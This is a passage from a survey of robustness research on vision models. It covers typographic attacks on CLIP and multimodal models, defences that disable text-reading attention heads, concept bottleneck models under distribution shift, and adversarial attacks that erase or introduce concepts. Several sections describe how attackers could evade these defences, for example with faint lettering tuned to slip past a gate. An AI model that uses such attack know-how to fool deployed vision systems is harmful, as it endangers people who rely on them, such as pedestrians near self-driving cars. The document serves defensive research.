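Training minimises ‖o − ô‖² on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. Each encoder receives the output of one head, so every feature belongs to one head. Liu and colleagues trained encoders for heads in the last fifth of the network's layers and used two scores to decide which heads carry information about text.

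The Clarity Score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. For a feature c and the N images that activate it, the score is the average cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors u:

CS(c) = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(uᵢ, uⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images all show much the same thing, while a feature for lettering scores low because it responds to camera lenses, book covers and shop signs that have little in common besides the lettering.

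The Text Attribution Score measures how much a feature depends on patches that contain text. To know where the text is, the researchers shrink each photograph slightly and print a word in the strip this frees up. Let aⱼ be the head's attention to token j and gⱼ the amount by which that token's content supports the feature. The feature's total support is b = Σ aⱼgⱼ, and its sensitivity to slightly more attention on token j is

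sⱼ = aⱼ(gⱼ − b)

This is positive when a token supports the feature more than the head's weighted average. TAS is the average of s over the text patches, with negative values set to zero, and TAS′ is the same average over the other patches. The normalised score is

nTAS = TAS / (TAS + TAS′)

Suppose a head divides its attention among a patch with a word (a = 0.5, g = 4), a patch of dog (a = 0.25, g = 3) and a patch of sky (a = 0.25, g = 0). Then b = 2.75, and the sensitivities are 0.625, 0.0625 and a negative number that counts as zero. TAS is 0.625 and TAS′ is 0.031, so nTAS is 0.95, which means the feature depends almost entirely on the word.

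A head's score is the average over its features. Liu and colleagues select heads whose Clarity Score is at least one standard deviation below the average for their layer. This method requires no labels. Alternatively, they select heads with an unusually high nTAS, using a small set of artificial attacks to choose the cutoff.

### Shifting attention and adding a gate

The edit takes the selected heads' attention away from the image patches and gives it to the class token. If a₀ is the class token's attention to itself and aᵢ its attention to patch i, the new values are

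a₀′ = α

aᵢ′ = (1 − α)aᵢ / Σ aⱼ, summed over all patches j

The researchers set α to 1, so these heads no longer pass anything from the patches to the class token.

This affects every image, including those without any text. Liu and colleagues therefore added a gate that measures φ, the length of the vector a head adds to the class token. They recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ on clean photographs, and the gated version disables the head only when

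(φ − μ)/σ > θ

The gate is not always very selective. The researchers tuned θ separately for each model and selection score, and the best value was 0.25 in four of the ten cases. If φ followed a normal distribution, a head with that threshold would be disabled on about 40% of clean images.

### Results on five CLIP models

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five CLIP models. RTA-100, PAINT and the photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues contain mostly handwritten notes. For the last set, an image generator added neon signs, billboards and other lettering.

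| Method | Clean images | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues | PAINT | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| nTAS | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity Score with gate | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
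| nTAS with gate | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

Liu and colleagues report improvements of "up to 46.9%", meaning percentage points. The largest came from ViT-H/14 on the Materzyńska photographs, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. This case is unusually favourable because the set has fewer than 200 photographs and only eight different attack words. Across all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median gain with the Clarity Score was about 18.5 points. The smallest gain was 6.4 points, for ViT-L/14 on PAINT, and its confidence interval included zero.

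The reported drop of up to 1% on clean images is also an average over the models. The largest model lost 3.3 points with the Clarity Score, although the gate reduced this to 0.4. On ViT-L/14, Dyslexify did better than the new method on RTA-100 and PAINT. The comparison also leaves out blurring, the defence that had beaten Dyslexify.

Removing random heads had raised accuracy in the Waterbirds test, so the selected heads need to be compared with random ones here too. For each model, Liu and colleagues disabled 20 random sets of the same size. On attacked images, the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, and accuracy on clean images fell by 4 to 12 points. Disabling the heads selected with the Clarity Score worked better than disabling the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest. This is good evidence that the method finds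 heads that carry information about text.

The dictionaries may not be essential for ranking the heads. The researchers disabled heads one at a time and compared the effects with each method's ranking. The Clarity Score had a rank correlation with these effects of 0.71 in ViT-B/16 and 0.40 in ViT-H/14. A simple gradient measure that uses no dictionary reached 0.65 and 0.40, although it needs images with added text.

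### Why lettering is easier to isolate than clothing

These results show that researchers can find a concept inside a large model and suppress it with little damage to most other abilities. But lettering is close to an ideal case, because a word is easy to add to a photograph, the researcher knows exactly which patches it occupies, and any effect it has on the predicted class counts as an error.

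Clothing has none of these advantages, and none of these studies tested whether a few attention heads encode "coat" as a few encode lettering. If those heads also encode the shape of shoulders and arms, disabling the heads would make the car worse at finding people.

Even the text heads don't correspond neatly to the concept "misleading word". Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, ask whether models like CLIP encode what written words mean or mainly respond to how they look. For the heads that Liu and colleagues selected, appearance seems to matter more. Scrambled letters gave almost the same nTAS ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.79). In ViT-B/16, even blank borders gave a useful ranking, so some of its heads probably respond to edges in general. Disabling such heads cannot target misleading notes while sparing useful text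 such as road signs.

The Clarity Score can also be unreliable if the images are poorly chosen. When Liu and colleagues scored heads on images containing only five different words, the score's correlation with the true effects fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. Images that share a word look similar to CLIP, so a text feature can look like an object feature. Street photographs full of the same few signs might cause this problem.

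### Tasks that need reading

A self-driving car has to recognise a pedestrian whatever is printed on their shirt, but it also has to read a "no left turn" sign. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) introduce RIO-Bench, a benchmark that tests both abilities. It pairs each photograph with one question about an object and another about the text, each with and without a misleading word added.

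LLaVA-1.5-7B is a model that answers questions about images. Training it to ignore added words raised its accuracy on attacked object questions from 73.7% to 98.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary reading questions from 49.5% to 30.3%. Training it on attacked questions of both kinds gave 97.9% on objects and 53.3% on reading. A model can therefore learn to resist misleading words without losing the ability to read, at least when the question makes clear whether to read the words or ignore them. The training and test attacks came from the same benchmark, so the gains might be smaller on other kinds of attack.

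CLIP's image encoder receives no question, so it has no information about whether the text matters. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes one alternative, an image encoder that takes a written instruction to read the text or ignore it. An engineer could also keep two copies of the encoder, leaving one unedited for signs and disabling the text heads in the one used for pedestrians. That would protect the pedestrian classifier, but a fake sign could still fool the unedited copy.

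### Larger multimodal models

Many newer systems pass the output of an image encoder to a large language model. Westerhoff and colleagues gave several of them the same choice between the object and the word on the note. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
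| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Both LLaVA models use the same CLIP image encoder, which scored only 33.9% on its own. The encoder's output must therefore still contain a good deal of information about the object, which a larger language model can use better, so removing the text is not the only way to fix the error. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are now old models, and we cannot infer from these figures how their successors would do.

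Disabling text heads has helped such systems much less than it helped CLIP. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reported substantial gains on RIO-Bench with an earlier method. In the later study, the gains on attacked questions were mostly one to two points for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, and InternVL3.5 did not improve. For the 12B version of Gemma 3, disabling a random set of heads worked about as well as disabling the text heads, except on the hardest questions. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty because these systems often use the patch tokens as well as the class token, so a word can reach the language model by other routes.

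Defences that disable heads also require access to the model's internals, which companies often don't provide. *QuISE* (2026) works on the image instead. It finds text that influences the answer and replaces it with irrelevant words in two ways, producing two edited images. It changes the original answer only if both images lead to the same new answer.

### Attackers who know the defence

Neither Hufe and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested against an attacker who knows which heads are disabled. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test isn't feasible because nobody can use gradients to optimise a written word, but an attacker with a copy of the edited model could instead try thousands of words, typefaces, sizes and positions and print the combination that works best. Hufe and colleagues also warn that someone could use their findings to strengthen attacks on unprotected models, by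 designing text that draws more attention from the heads they identified.

Liu and colleagues expect a change of wording or typeface to make little difference, because the selected heads respond to lettering in general. They say heavily warped or very faint text could plausibly get around the defence, as could text that works through heads they did not select. The gate may add another weakness, since it leaves a head active while its output stays below the threshold. If several heads each contribute a little, some lettering might be weak enough to pass the gate but still strong enough to change the answer. An attacker could search for such lettering with only a printer and a copy of the model.

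## Concept bottleneck models tested on changed images

A concept bottleneck model has its concepts built in, whereas most of the methods so far look for a concept inside a trained classifier. It first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the class from that list alone. For the hypothetical car, it might predict "head: yes, arms: yes, coat: no" and, from those, the label "person". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this old idea the form that most later work uses.

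### Training and correction

The concept predictor g turns an image x into concept scores ĉ = g(x), and the head f turns those scores into a class:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Training needs images labelled with both the true concepts c and the class y. Let L_C be the loss on the concepts and L_Y the loss on the class. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts.

- Independent: g minimises L_C(g(x), c) and f minimises L_Y(f(c), y). The head learns from true concepts, although in use it receives predicted ones.
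- Sequential: g trains in the same way, and then f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y). The head can adapt to the predictor's usual mistakes.
- Joint: both parts train together to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c). A small λ puts class accuracy ahead of accurate concepts, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary classifier.

A person can also correct a concept while the model is in use. If the model reports a bone spur in a knee X-ray but a radiologist sees that it is a flaw in the image, the radiologist can set that concept to "absent" and the head recomputes the result. Koh and colleagues simulated this with concept values that radiologists had already recorded. On an arthritis scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical grading error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

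How much correcting the concepts helps depends on how the model was trained. When all ten concepts were corrected, the independent model did best because its head had learned from true concept values. In a joint model with a very small λ, corrections made the predicted grades slightly less accurate because the model's concept scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

### Bottlenecks added to a trained model

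Labelling every training image with dozens of concepts is expensive, so later designs build the bottleneck on top of a frozen model such as CLIP. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model uses concept vectors found from example images or from text. A label-free one takes its list of concepts from a language model and scores them through CLIP's matching of images and words. In the simplest version, φ(x) is CLIP's representation of the image, each row of the matrix C is a concept vector, and W and b belong to the head:

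ĉ = Cφ(x)

class scores = Wĉ + b = WCφ(x) + b

This saves a lot of labelling, but the bottleneck can then restrict the classifier very little. If φ(x) has 512 numbers and the list has 4,589 concepts, the concept scores will usually contain all the information in φ(x), and an unrestricted head could reproduce any linear classifier on φ(x), including one that relies on coats. Penalising the head for using many concepts limits which classifiers it can reproduce.

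### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested their models on changed images with a dataset called TravelingBirds. They cut birds of 200 species out of photographs and gave each species its own kind of background. For example, all robins might appear against the sky. In the test images, they shuffled the backgrounds among the species. The models used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the percentage of birds misclassified, next to the results of models trained and tested on the original photographs.

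| Model | Original photographs | Shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 48.2 |

The bottleneck models were worse on the original photographs and clearly better on the shuffled ones, where they still misidentified almost half of the birds. Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds and the predictor is less likely to associate them with any one background.

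That explanation is bad news for the car. If nearly everyone in the training city wears a coat, the predictor sees arms almost only inside coat sleeves, and it may learn to recognise "arms" by the sleeve. Koh and colleagues themselves don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. Two things have to hold on the new images:

ĉ ≈ c, and p_test(y | c) = p_train(y | c)

The predictor must still recognise the concepts, and the concepts must still indicate the same classes as before. The head must also use each score only as a measure of the concept it is named after, but often it does not.

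### Leakage

Concept scores are usually decimals, which can encode more than whether the concept is present. Suppose the car's only concept is "arms", and its training images show people in coats and undressed shop dummies. Both have arms, so the presence of arms doesn't distinguish them. But if the predictor scores arms in coat sleeves at 0.9 and bare arms at 0.7, a head with a threshold of 0.8 classifies every training image correctly. Abroad, a pedestrian whose robe leaves the arms bare scores 0.7. The model then fails to recognize the person even though it detects the arms correctly, and its explanation doesn't mention coats.

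Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the class as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The predicted score Ĉᵢ contains more information about the class Y than the true concept Cᵢ does. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a severe case of leakage, in which the true concept does not help predict the class but a head that reads the decimal scores still reaches high accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it predict "male".

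One remedy is a hard bottleneck, which rounds each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. In the example, people and dummies would both get a 1, so no head could separate them. Rounding stops the leak but also removes the accuracy that came from it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) compares bottlenecks with and without rounding.

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage mainly on the grounds that real concept lists nearly always omit something the task needs, so a model without any leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. This argument is convincing for familiar images but much weaker for robustness, because leaked information has no name and an engineer can't check whether it will still be valid in another country. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the worry about spurious correlations legitimate, but treats it as a problem of neural networks in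 general and doesn't try to answer it.

Leakage can also make human corrections less effective. Some designs represent each concept by a long vector, or add a direct path from the image to the head, to make up for missing concepts. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to bird photographs and then corrected every concept. A model with concept vectors remained significantly less accurate than on clean photographs, because the vectors still contained information from the noisy image. A plain bottleneck was as accurate as on clean photographs with the same corrections, because each correction replaces the concept's score with a fixed value.

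Their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector plus a part r(x) that depends on the image, and shrinks the second part when the model is unsure of the concept:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p))·r(x)

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probability p. It is 1 when p = 0.5, which removes r(x) completely, and 0.47 when p = 0.9, which keeps about half of it. The method relies on the model's predictions being less certain for unfamiliar images. If the model made a confident but wrong prediction for such an image, the leaked information would pass through.

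A low leakage score can be misleading. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) scores leakage, the extra information about the class, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using scores of this kind, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, 0.108 for a probabilistic one and 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM scores low because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, which defeats the purpose of a bottleneck. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in the label-free design, one of the three designs in the largest test on damaged images.

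### What image corruption does to the concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) trained three designs on clean images and tested them on damaged ones. The designs were the label-free model, the post-hoc model and DCBM, which cuts training images into segments, groups similar segments and uses one from each group as a concept. All three used the same frozen CLIP encoder. The researchers damaged the test images in ten ways, each at five levels. Four types of damage came from a standard benchmark (motion blur, noise, compression and fog), and six imitated faulty sensors or obstructions, such as dead pixels, missing scan lines and dirt on the lens.

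The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet and on CUB, the bird photograph dataset that Koh and colleagues used to make TravelingBirds. Accuracy on corrupted images is averaged over the ten kinds of corruption at the middle severity level. The last two rows are for CLIP without a bottleneck.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CUB, clean | CUB, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
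| DCBM | 69.8 | 45.1 | 75.8 | 35.1 |
| Label-free | 75.5 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 39.7 |
| Post-hoc | 72.0 | 49.7 | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| CLIP with class names | 68.3 | 50.7 | 55.4 | 41.0 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP | 79.7 | 56.7 | 81.4 | 59.1 |

A plain linear classifier was more accurate than every concept bottleneck model tested, on both clean and damaged images. On ImageNet, the bottleneck models lost about as much accuracy from the damage as the linear classifier did, between 22 and 25 points. On the bird images, they lost 27 to 41 points, while the linear classifier lost 22.

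The label-free model held up best on ImageNet and the post-hoc model on CUB, so neither design is better in general. The post-hoc model may have done so well on CUB because its 112 concepts there came from photographs that people had labelled for each attribute. But the models also differed in the number of concepts, and the study didn't separate the two effects.

At the harshest level, noise reduced every model's accuracy the most, to between 5% and 9% on ImageNet. Covering a large patch of the image reduced accuracy on ImageNet the least, to between 47% and 54%.

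Zhang and colleagues measured how much the ranking of the concepts changed. They did not check the concepts against human labels, so the study doesn't show how accurate the concepts were. The table gives averages at the harshest level, in per cent.

| Model | ImageNet, top concept changed | ImageNet, accuracy | CUB, top concept changed | CUB, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 91 | 27 | 100 | 16 |
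| Label-free | 83 | 35 | 94 | 23 |
| Post-hoc | 82 | 32 | 89 | 29 |

CLIP's representation changed less than one might expect from these figures. On ImageNet, the cosine similarity between its representations of the changed and clean images averaged 0.72. DCBM magnifies small changes because a softmax turns its 2,048 scores into tiny, nearly equal numbers, which the model then divides by their usual spread. In one photograph of a cockatoo, dead pixels lowered the top concept's score by 0.00008. After the division, the drop was from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model labelled the bird an egret.

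A model's top concept can change while its predicted class is still correct, though. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the mildest level of dead pixels changed DCBM's top concept in 78% of images, while accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. With hundreds or thousands of concepts, many of them probably similar, a small change can reorder the list. The ranking is therefore a better measure of how stable the explanations are than of how often the model is wrong.

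Some concept scores changed much more than others. For each concept, the researchers averaged the absolute change in its score over all kinds and levels of damage. They then removed the concepts with the largest averages and retrained the head on clean images. At the middle level of damage, this raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB. Removing the same number of concepts at random never helped, so the gain came from choosing the right concepts. Every pruned model still did worse than the linear classifier.

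DCBM's most stable concepts were large crops of whole objects, and its least stable were small, thin slivers. This could be a problem for driving, because a distant pedestrian's arms and legs are also small and thin.

### Objects that are partly hidden

Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, tried to make concepts easier to recognise when something blocks the view. Their model, CAVE, represents each class as a box in three dimensions with features spread over its surface. Training fits the features to photographs in which the object's orientation is known, so a feature for the front wheel stays at the front of the bicycle. The researchers then group the features of each class into a small number of concepts, h. To classify a photograph, the model compares the representation fᵢ of each location with all the concepts and finds the closest. The score of class y is

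s_y = Σ max over k of cos(fᵢ, h_y,k), summed over the locations whose closest concept belongs to y

A hidden wheel adds nothing to the score, but the visible parts still count. The table gives accuracy in per cent as more of the object is hidden. PIP-Net is a classifier that compares parts of an image with typical examples.

| Model | Fully visible | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
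|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free bottleneck | 98.4 | 89.5 | 68.7 | 40.9 |
| PIP-Net | 96.1 | 88.3 | 73.9 | 50.1 |
| CAVE | 99.4 | 96.9 | 86.6 | 54.7 |

With about half the object hidden, CAVE beat the label-free bottleneck by a large margin of 18 points, but it had extra help because its training images came with the orientation of each object. On another test set, which varied pose, shape, texture, surroundings and weather, the label-free model did slightly better, with 83.6% against 81.4%. The objects were things like cars, boats and chairs, and a box may be a poor model of a walking person. CAVE also finds its own concepts, so an engineer can't exclude clothing beforehand.

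### When a visible concept changes its meaning

Differences in clothing would cause errors even with a perfect concept predictor. Suppose the car's bottleneck always recognises "body" and "coat" correctly. Its head may still be the one from the theory section, body + 2 × coat − 1.5, which misses a pedestrian in a robe even though the model correctly detects a body and no coat. Human correction of the concepts wouldn't help, because they are all correct. The error comes from the weight of 2, which reflects how people dressed in the training city. The bottleneck makes that weight easy to find, and an engineer who knows about the new country could lower it.

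Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, developed a way to adjust such weights automatically after deployment. Their method, CONDA, receives new images without labels, one batch at a time, and makes three changes for each batch:

- It moves the concept vectors C so that the scores for each class look more like those in training. This is meant for noise, blur and similar damage.
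- It retrains the head's weights W and b, for cases where concepts now indicate different classes.
- It adds a few new concept vectors C̃ with their own weights W̃ and b̃, in case the original list was incomplete.

The class scores become

(WC + W̃C̃)φ(x) + b + b̃

The new images have no labels, so CONDA predicts them with two classifiers built on the same frozen model. One uses the class names, and the other is a linear classifier trained on the old data. For each image, CONDA uses the prediction with higher confidence.

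Waterbirds is the closest parallel to the clothing problem. In the changed images, the lake or forest behind the bird is just as easy to see, but it no longer appears with the same birds. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the two classes.

| Model | Familiar pairing | After the shift | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 97.8 | 32.0 | 60.7 |
| Bottleneck with learned concepts | 98.8 | 45.0 | 61.1 |
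| Label-free bottleneck | 98.8 | 46.2 | 62.7 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP | 97.4 | 54.1 | – |
| CLIP with class names | 82.6 | 61.1 | – |

Before adaptation, all three bottlenecks did worse than a coin toss and worse than the linear classifier. Adaptation raised the post-hoc model's score by almost 29 points, but the adapted models only matched CLIP with class names, which had supplied some of the guessed labels.

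Adaptation lowers accuracy when the guesses are worse than the model's own predictions. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy of the bottleneck with learned concepts fell from 89.8% to 85.1%, probably because the two guessing classifiers scored only 66.7% and 84.1%. The same bottleneck also lost 2.5 points on tissue images from a new hospital. If the car's guessing classifiers mistook people in robes for background, CONDA could train the car to keep missing them.

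Choi and colleagues examined how the weights of one bottleneck had changed and found that land-related concepts now counted towards "waterbird". The model had learned the new correlation but was still using the background, so another change of surroundings could make it fail again. They also found that the bottleneck's original list had contained no bird concepts. Three of the five added concepts corresponded to feathers, wings and beaks, which should be a sounder basis for the decision.

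### Medical concepts tested across hospitals and patients

Bottlenecks suit medical images better than images of clothing, because many signs in an X-ray indicate the same disease wherever the patient is treated. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built a bottleneck called KnoBo on such signs. They used a language model to draw up 150 yes-or-no questions from medical documents, such as whether a lung has collapsed. They then trained a small classifier for each question, using a separate collection of images with written reports or captions. They also used a language model to judge whether each of the head's weights should be positive or negative on medical grounds, and added a penalty that pushed the weights in that direction.

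To make the test severe, the researchers took all the positive training cases from one group, such as men, and all the negative cases from another, then reversed the groups in the test images. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent before and after the reversal. Guessing would score 50%. The fine-tuned network is a large vision transformer.

| Reversed feature | Fine-tuned network | Linear classifier | KnoBo |
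|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: sex | 97.0 / 30.9 | 94.2 / 46.7 | 88.6 / 78.6 |
| X-ray: age | 97.4 / 3.2 | 95.0 / 11.4 | 88.8 / 38.8 |
| X-ray: race | 89.4 / 48.2 | 87.8 / 71.4 | 84.0 / 79.0 |
| X-ray: source of the data | 99.9 / 0.1 | 99.6 / 6.8 | 91.6 / 52.3 |
| Skin: skin colour | 96.9 / 59.2 | 90.8 / 65.8 | 89.2 / 75.8 |
| Skin: hospital | 99.2 / 10.0 | 100.0 / 27.1 | 88.2 / 77.5 |

KnoBo was much more robust than the other two in every row, but before the reversal it scored 5 to 11 points lower than the fine-tuned network. It was still worse than guessing when the correlation with age was reversed, so its concept scores must have contained much information about age. Some signs of disease are more common in older patients, so even perfect concepts would contain some information about age. On ordinary datasets without a planted correlation, KnoBo came within two points of the best method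 for X-rays but was six points behind the fine-tuned network for skin images.

The textbooks seem to matter little. Averaged over all the X-ray tests, concepts from textbooks gave 72.4%, concepts from medical research articles 73.7%, and concepts that a language model proposed without any documents 72.9%. The separately trained concept classifiers mattered more. When Yang and colleagues replaced them with CLIP's matching of images and words, the average fell from 73.7% to 69.9% for X-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4% for skin images. The separate training images probably helped because they lacked the planted correlations. An engineer could do the same for the car by training "arms" and "head" on photographs from many countries, even if the pictures labelled for the driving task all came from one country.

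Some of the benefit doesn't require a bottleneck. The researchers also fine-tuned a network on the same concept data and put an ordinary linear classifier on top. On reversed X-rays, it scored 55.1%, compared with 30.7% for a linear classifier without that training and 58.8% for KnoBo. The bottleneck added more on skin images, where KnoBo scored 70.5% and the fine-tuned classifier scored 59.1%.

Letting a model bypass its concepts may undo the gain. Yang and colleagues gave a post-hoc model the same list of concepts and a second predictor that used the image directly. The model scored 30.6% on the reversed X-rays, no better than the linear classifier without concepts. It also used CLIP's matching to score its concepts, so the second predictor may be only part of the reason for the low score.

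## Concept models tested against deliberate attack

Fog and a dirty lens damage an image regardless of which model processes it, but an attacker with a copy of the model can search for the change that harms that model most. A bottleneck that copes with blur may therefore still fail against much smaller changes. Researchers disagree about whether placing named concepts between the image and the answer makes such attacks harder or easier.

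### What a convincing test needs

The test attacker has to know the defence. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then brings the image back within the size limit ε and repeats. Some defences stop PGD only because they make these slopes useless. A hard bottleneck could do this by accident, since rounding a concept score to 0 or 1 leaves no slope to follow. The model's errors remain, though, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by leaving it out when computing the slopes. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on useless slopes. They broke six of these completely and the seventh in part.

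A single attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Croce and Hein's widely used 2020 test therefore runs four different attacks and counts an image as safe only if all four fail.

Any new defence also needs comparing with adversarial training, the contest between attacker and trainer from the first section:

minimise over the weights θ: average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

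Here L is the loss, and the maximum represents the attack. With a ten-step attack, each training step needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and it protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. If a bottleneck gives less protection than an ordinary classifier trained this way, its concepts are a poor reason to choose it for security. Most studies of attacks on bottlenecks omit this comparison.

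### Changing the concepts but not the class

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, attacked the concepts and left the class alone. Their attacker looks for a faint change δ that shifts the output of the concept predictor g as far as possible:

maximise the difference between g(x) and g(x + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class

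An erasure attack lowers the scores of concepts the model had reported as present until they fall below the threshold, and an introduction attack raises the scores of absent concepts above it. In a knee X-ray, an attack could make the model report a large bone spur while the arthritis grade stays the same. A doctor who trusts the list of concepts might then treat a problem the patient doesn't have.

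The researchers drew 500 test images from each of three datasets and skipped those the model already handled badly. They compared joint and sequential training with a hybrid, which trains the concept predictor alone for the first half of training and the whole model for the second. The table gives the percentage of targeted concepts that the attack erased. On the X-rays, where concepts have graded values, a concept counts as erased if its value changed by more than 2.

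| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Hybrid | 51 | 59 | 54 |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 18 | 23 | 1 |

When an attack on the joint model did not target the concept scores, it erased at most 4% of them, so an ordinary test would have missed the weakness. Sinha and colleagues think joint training does worst because a model that learns concepts and classes together is more likely to form spurious links between them.

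Their defence is adversarial training of the concept predictor. For each training image, they search for a faint change that makes the concept predictions as wrong as possible, then add the loss on the altered image to the usual losses for class and concepts. This more than halved the success of erasure attacks in most cases, but an attacker could still erase almost a quarter of the concepts in bird photographs.

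Attacks that erased some concepts and introduced others in the same image worked better. The researchers measured the damage by dividing the number of concepts present both before and after the attack by the number present at either time. For birds, the result was 0.25 with hybrid training and 0.54 with the defence added. If a bird had 30 concepts before the attack and 30 after it, only 12 of the original ones would remain with hybrid training alone, and 21 with the defence added.

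On the X-rays, the same attack shifted concept values by an average of 0.7 without the defence and 0.0019 with it. This reduction of several hundred times needs checking with other attacks, because the defence may only have made the model's gradients less useful to this one.

### Why two studies seemed to disagree

In 2024, Bader Rasheed and colleagues compared bottlenecks with ordinary networks under attacks on the final class prediction. According to the summary in *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), bottlenecks kept higher accuracy under weak to moderate attacks, particularly when their two parts were trained one after the other. This may be because the bottleneck filters out details the task doesn't need.

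This result doesn't contradict the findings of Sinha and colleagues, who measured changes in the concepts and deliberately kept the class fixed. Suppose the hypothetical car computes

score = head + arms + legs − 1.8

where each concept score lies between 0 and 1, a score above 0.5 means "present", and a positive total means "person". A fully visible pedestrian scores 1.2. If an attack erases the arms completely, the total is still 0.2, so the car recognises the person but gives a false account of what it saw. If another attack lowers all three scores to 0.55, the car still reports a head, arms and legs, but the total is −0.15 and it misses the person. Stable concepts do not guarantee a stable class, and the reverse is also true.

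### Attacking through an image generator

Zhang and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by testing the same pair of classifiers under two kinds of change. They used an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent code, into a picture. In the middle of it they placed a small encoder E and decoder D, with numbers between them that stand for named concepts:

x = g₂(D(E(g₁(z))))

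Here g₁ and g₂ are the two halves of the generator. A geometric change adds a small vector to z, which can alter anything the generator controls. A semantic change picks some concepts and swaps the number for "present" with the number for "absent" before g₂ generates the picture. The classifiers receive only the finished picture.

One classifier was a standard ResNet-50, and the other was a post-hoc bottleneck built on the same network. The generator for birds had 15 concepts, and the one for RIVAL-10, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs in ten everyday classes, had 18. The researchers kept only generated pictures on which both classifiers agreed, and took the shared answer as correct. The table shows how often, in per cent, each classifier then changed its answer for birds.

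| Change to the picture | Standard | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Latent code moved by up to 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Latent code moved by up to 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| One random concept flipped | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| Five random concepts flipped | 77.7 | 80.1 |
| Ten random concepts flipped | 90.0 | 90.4 |

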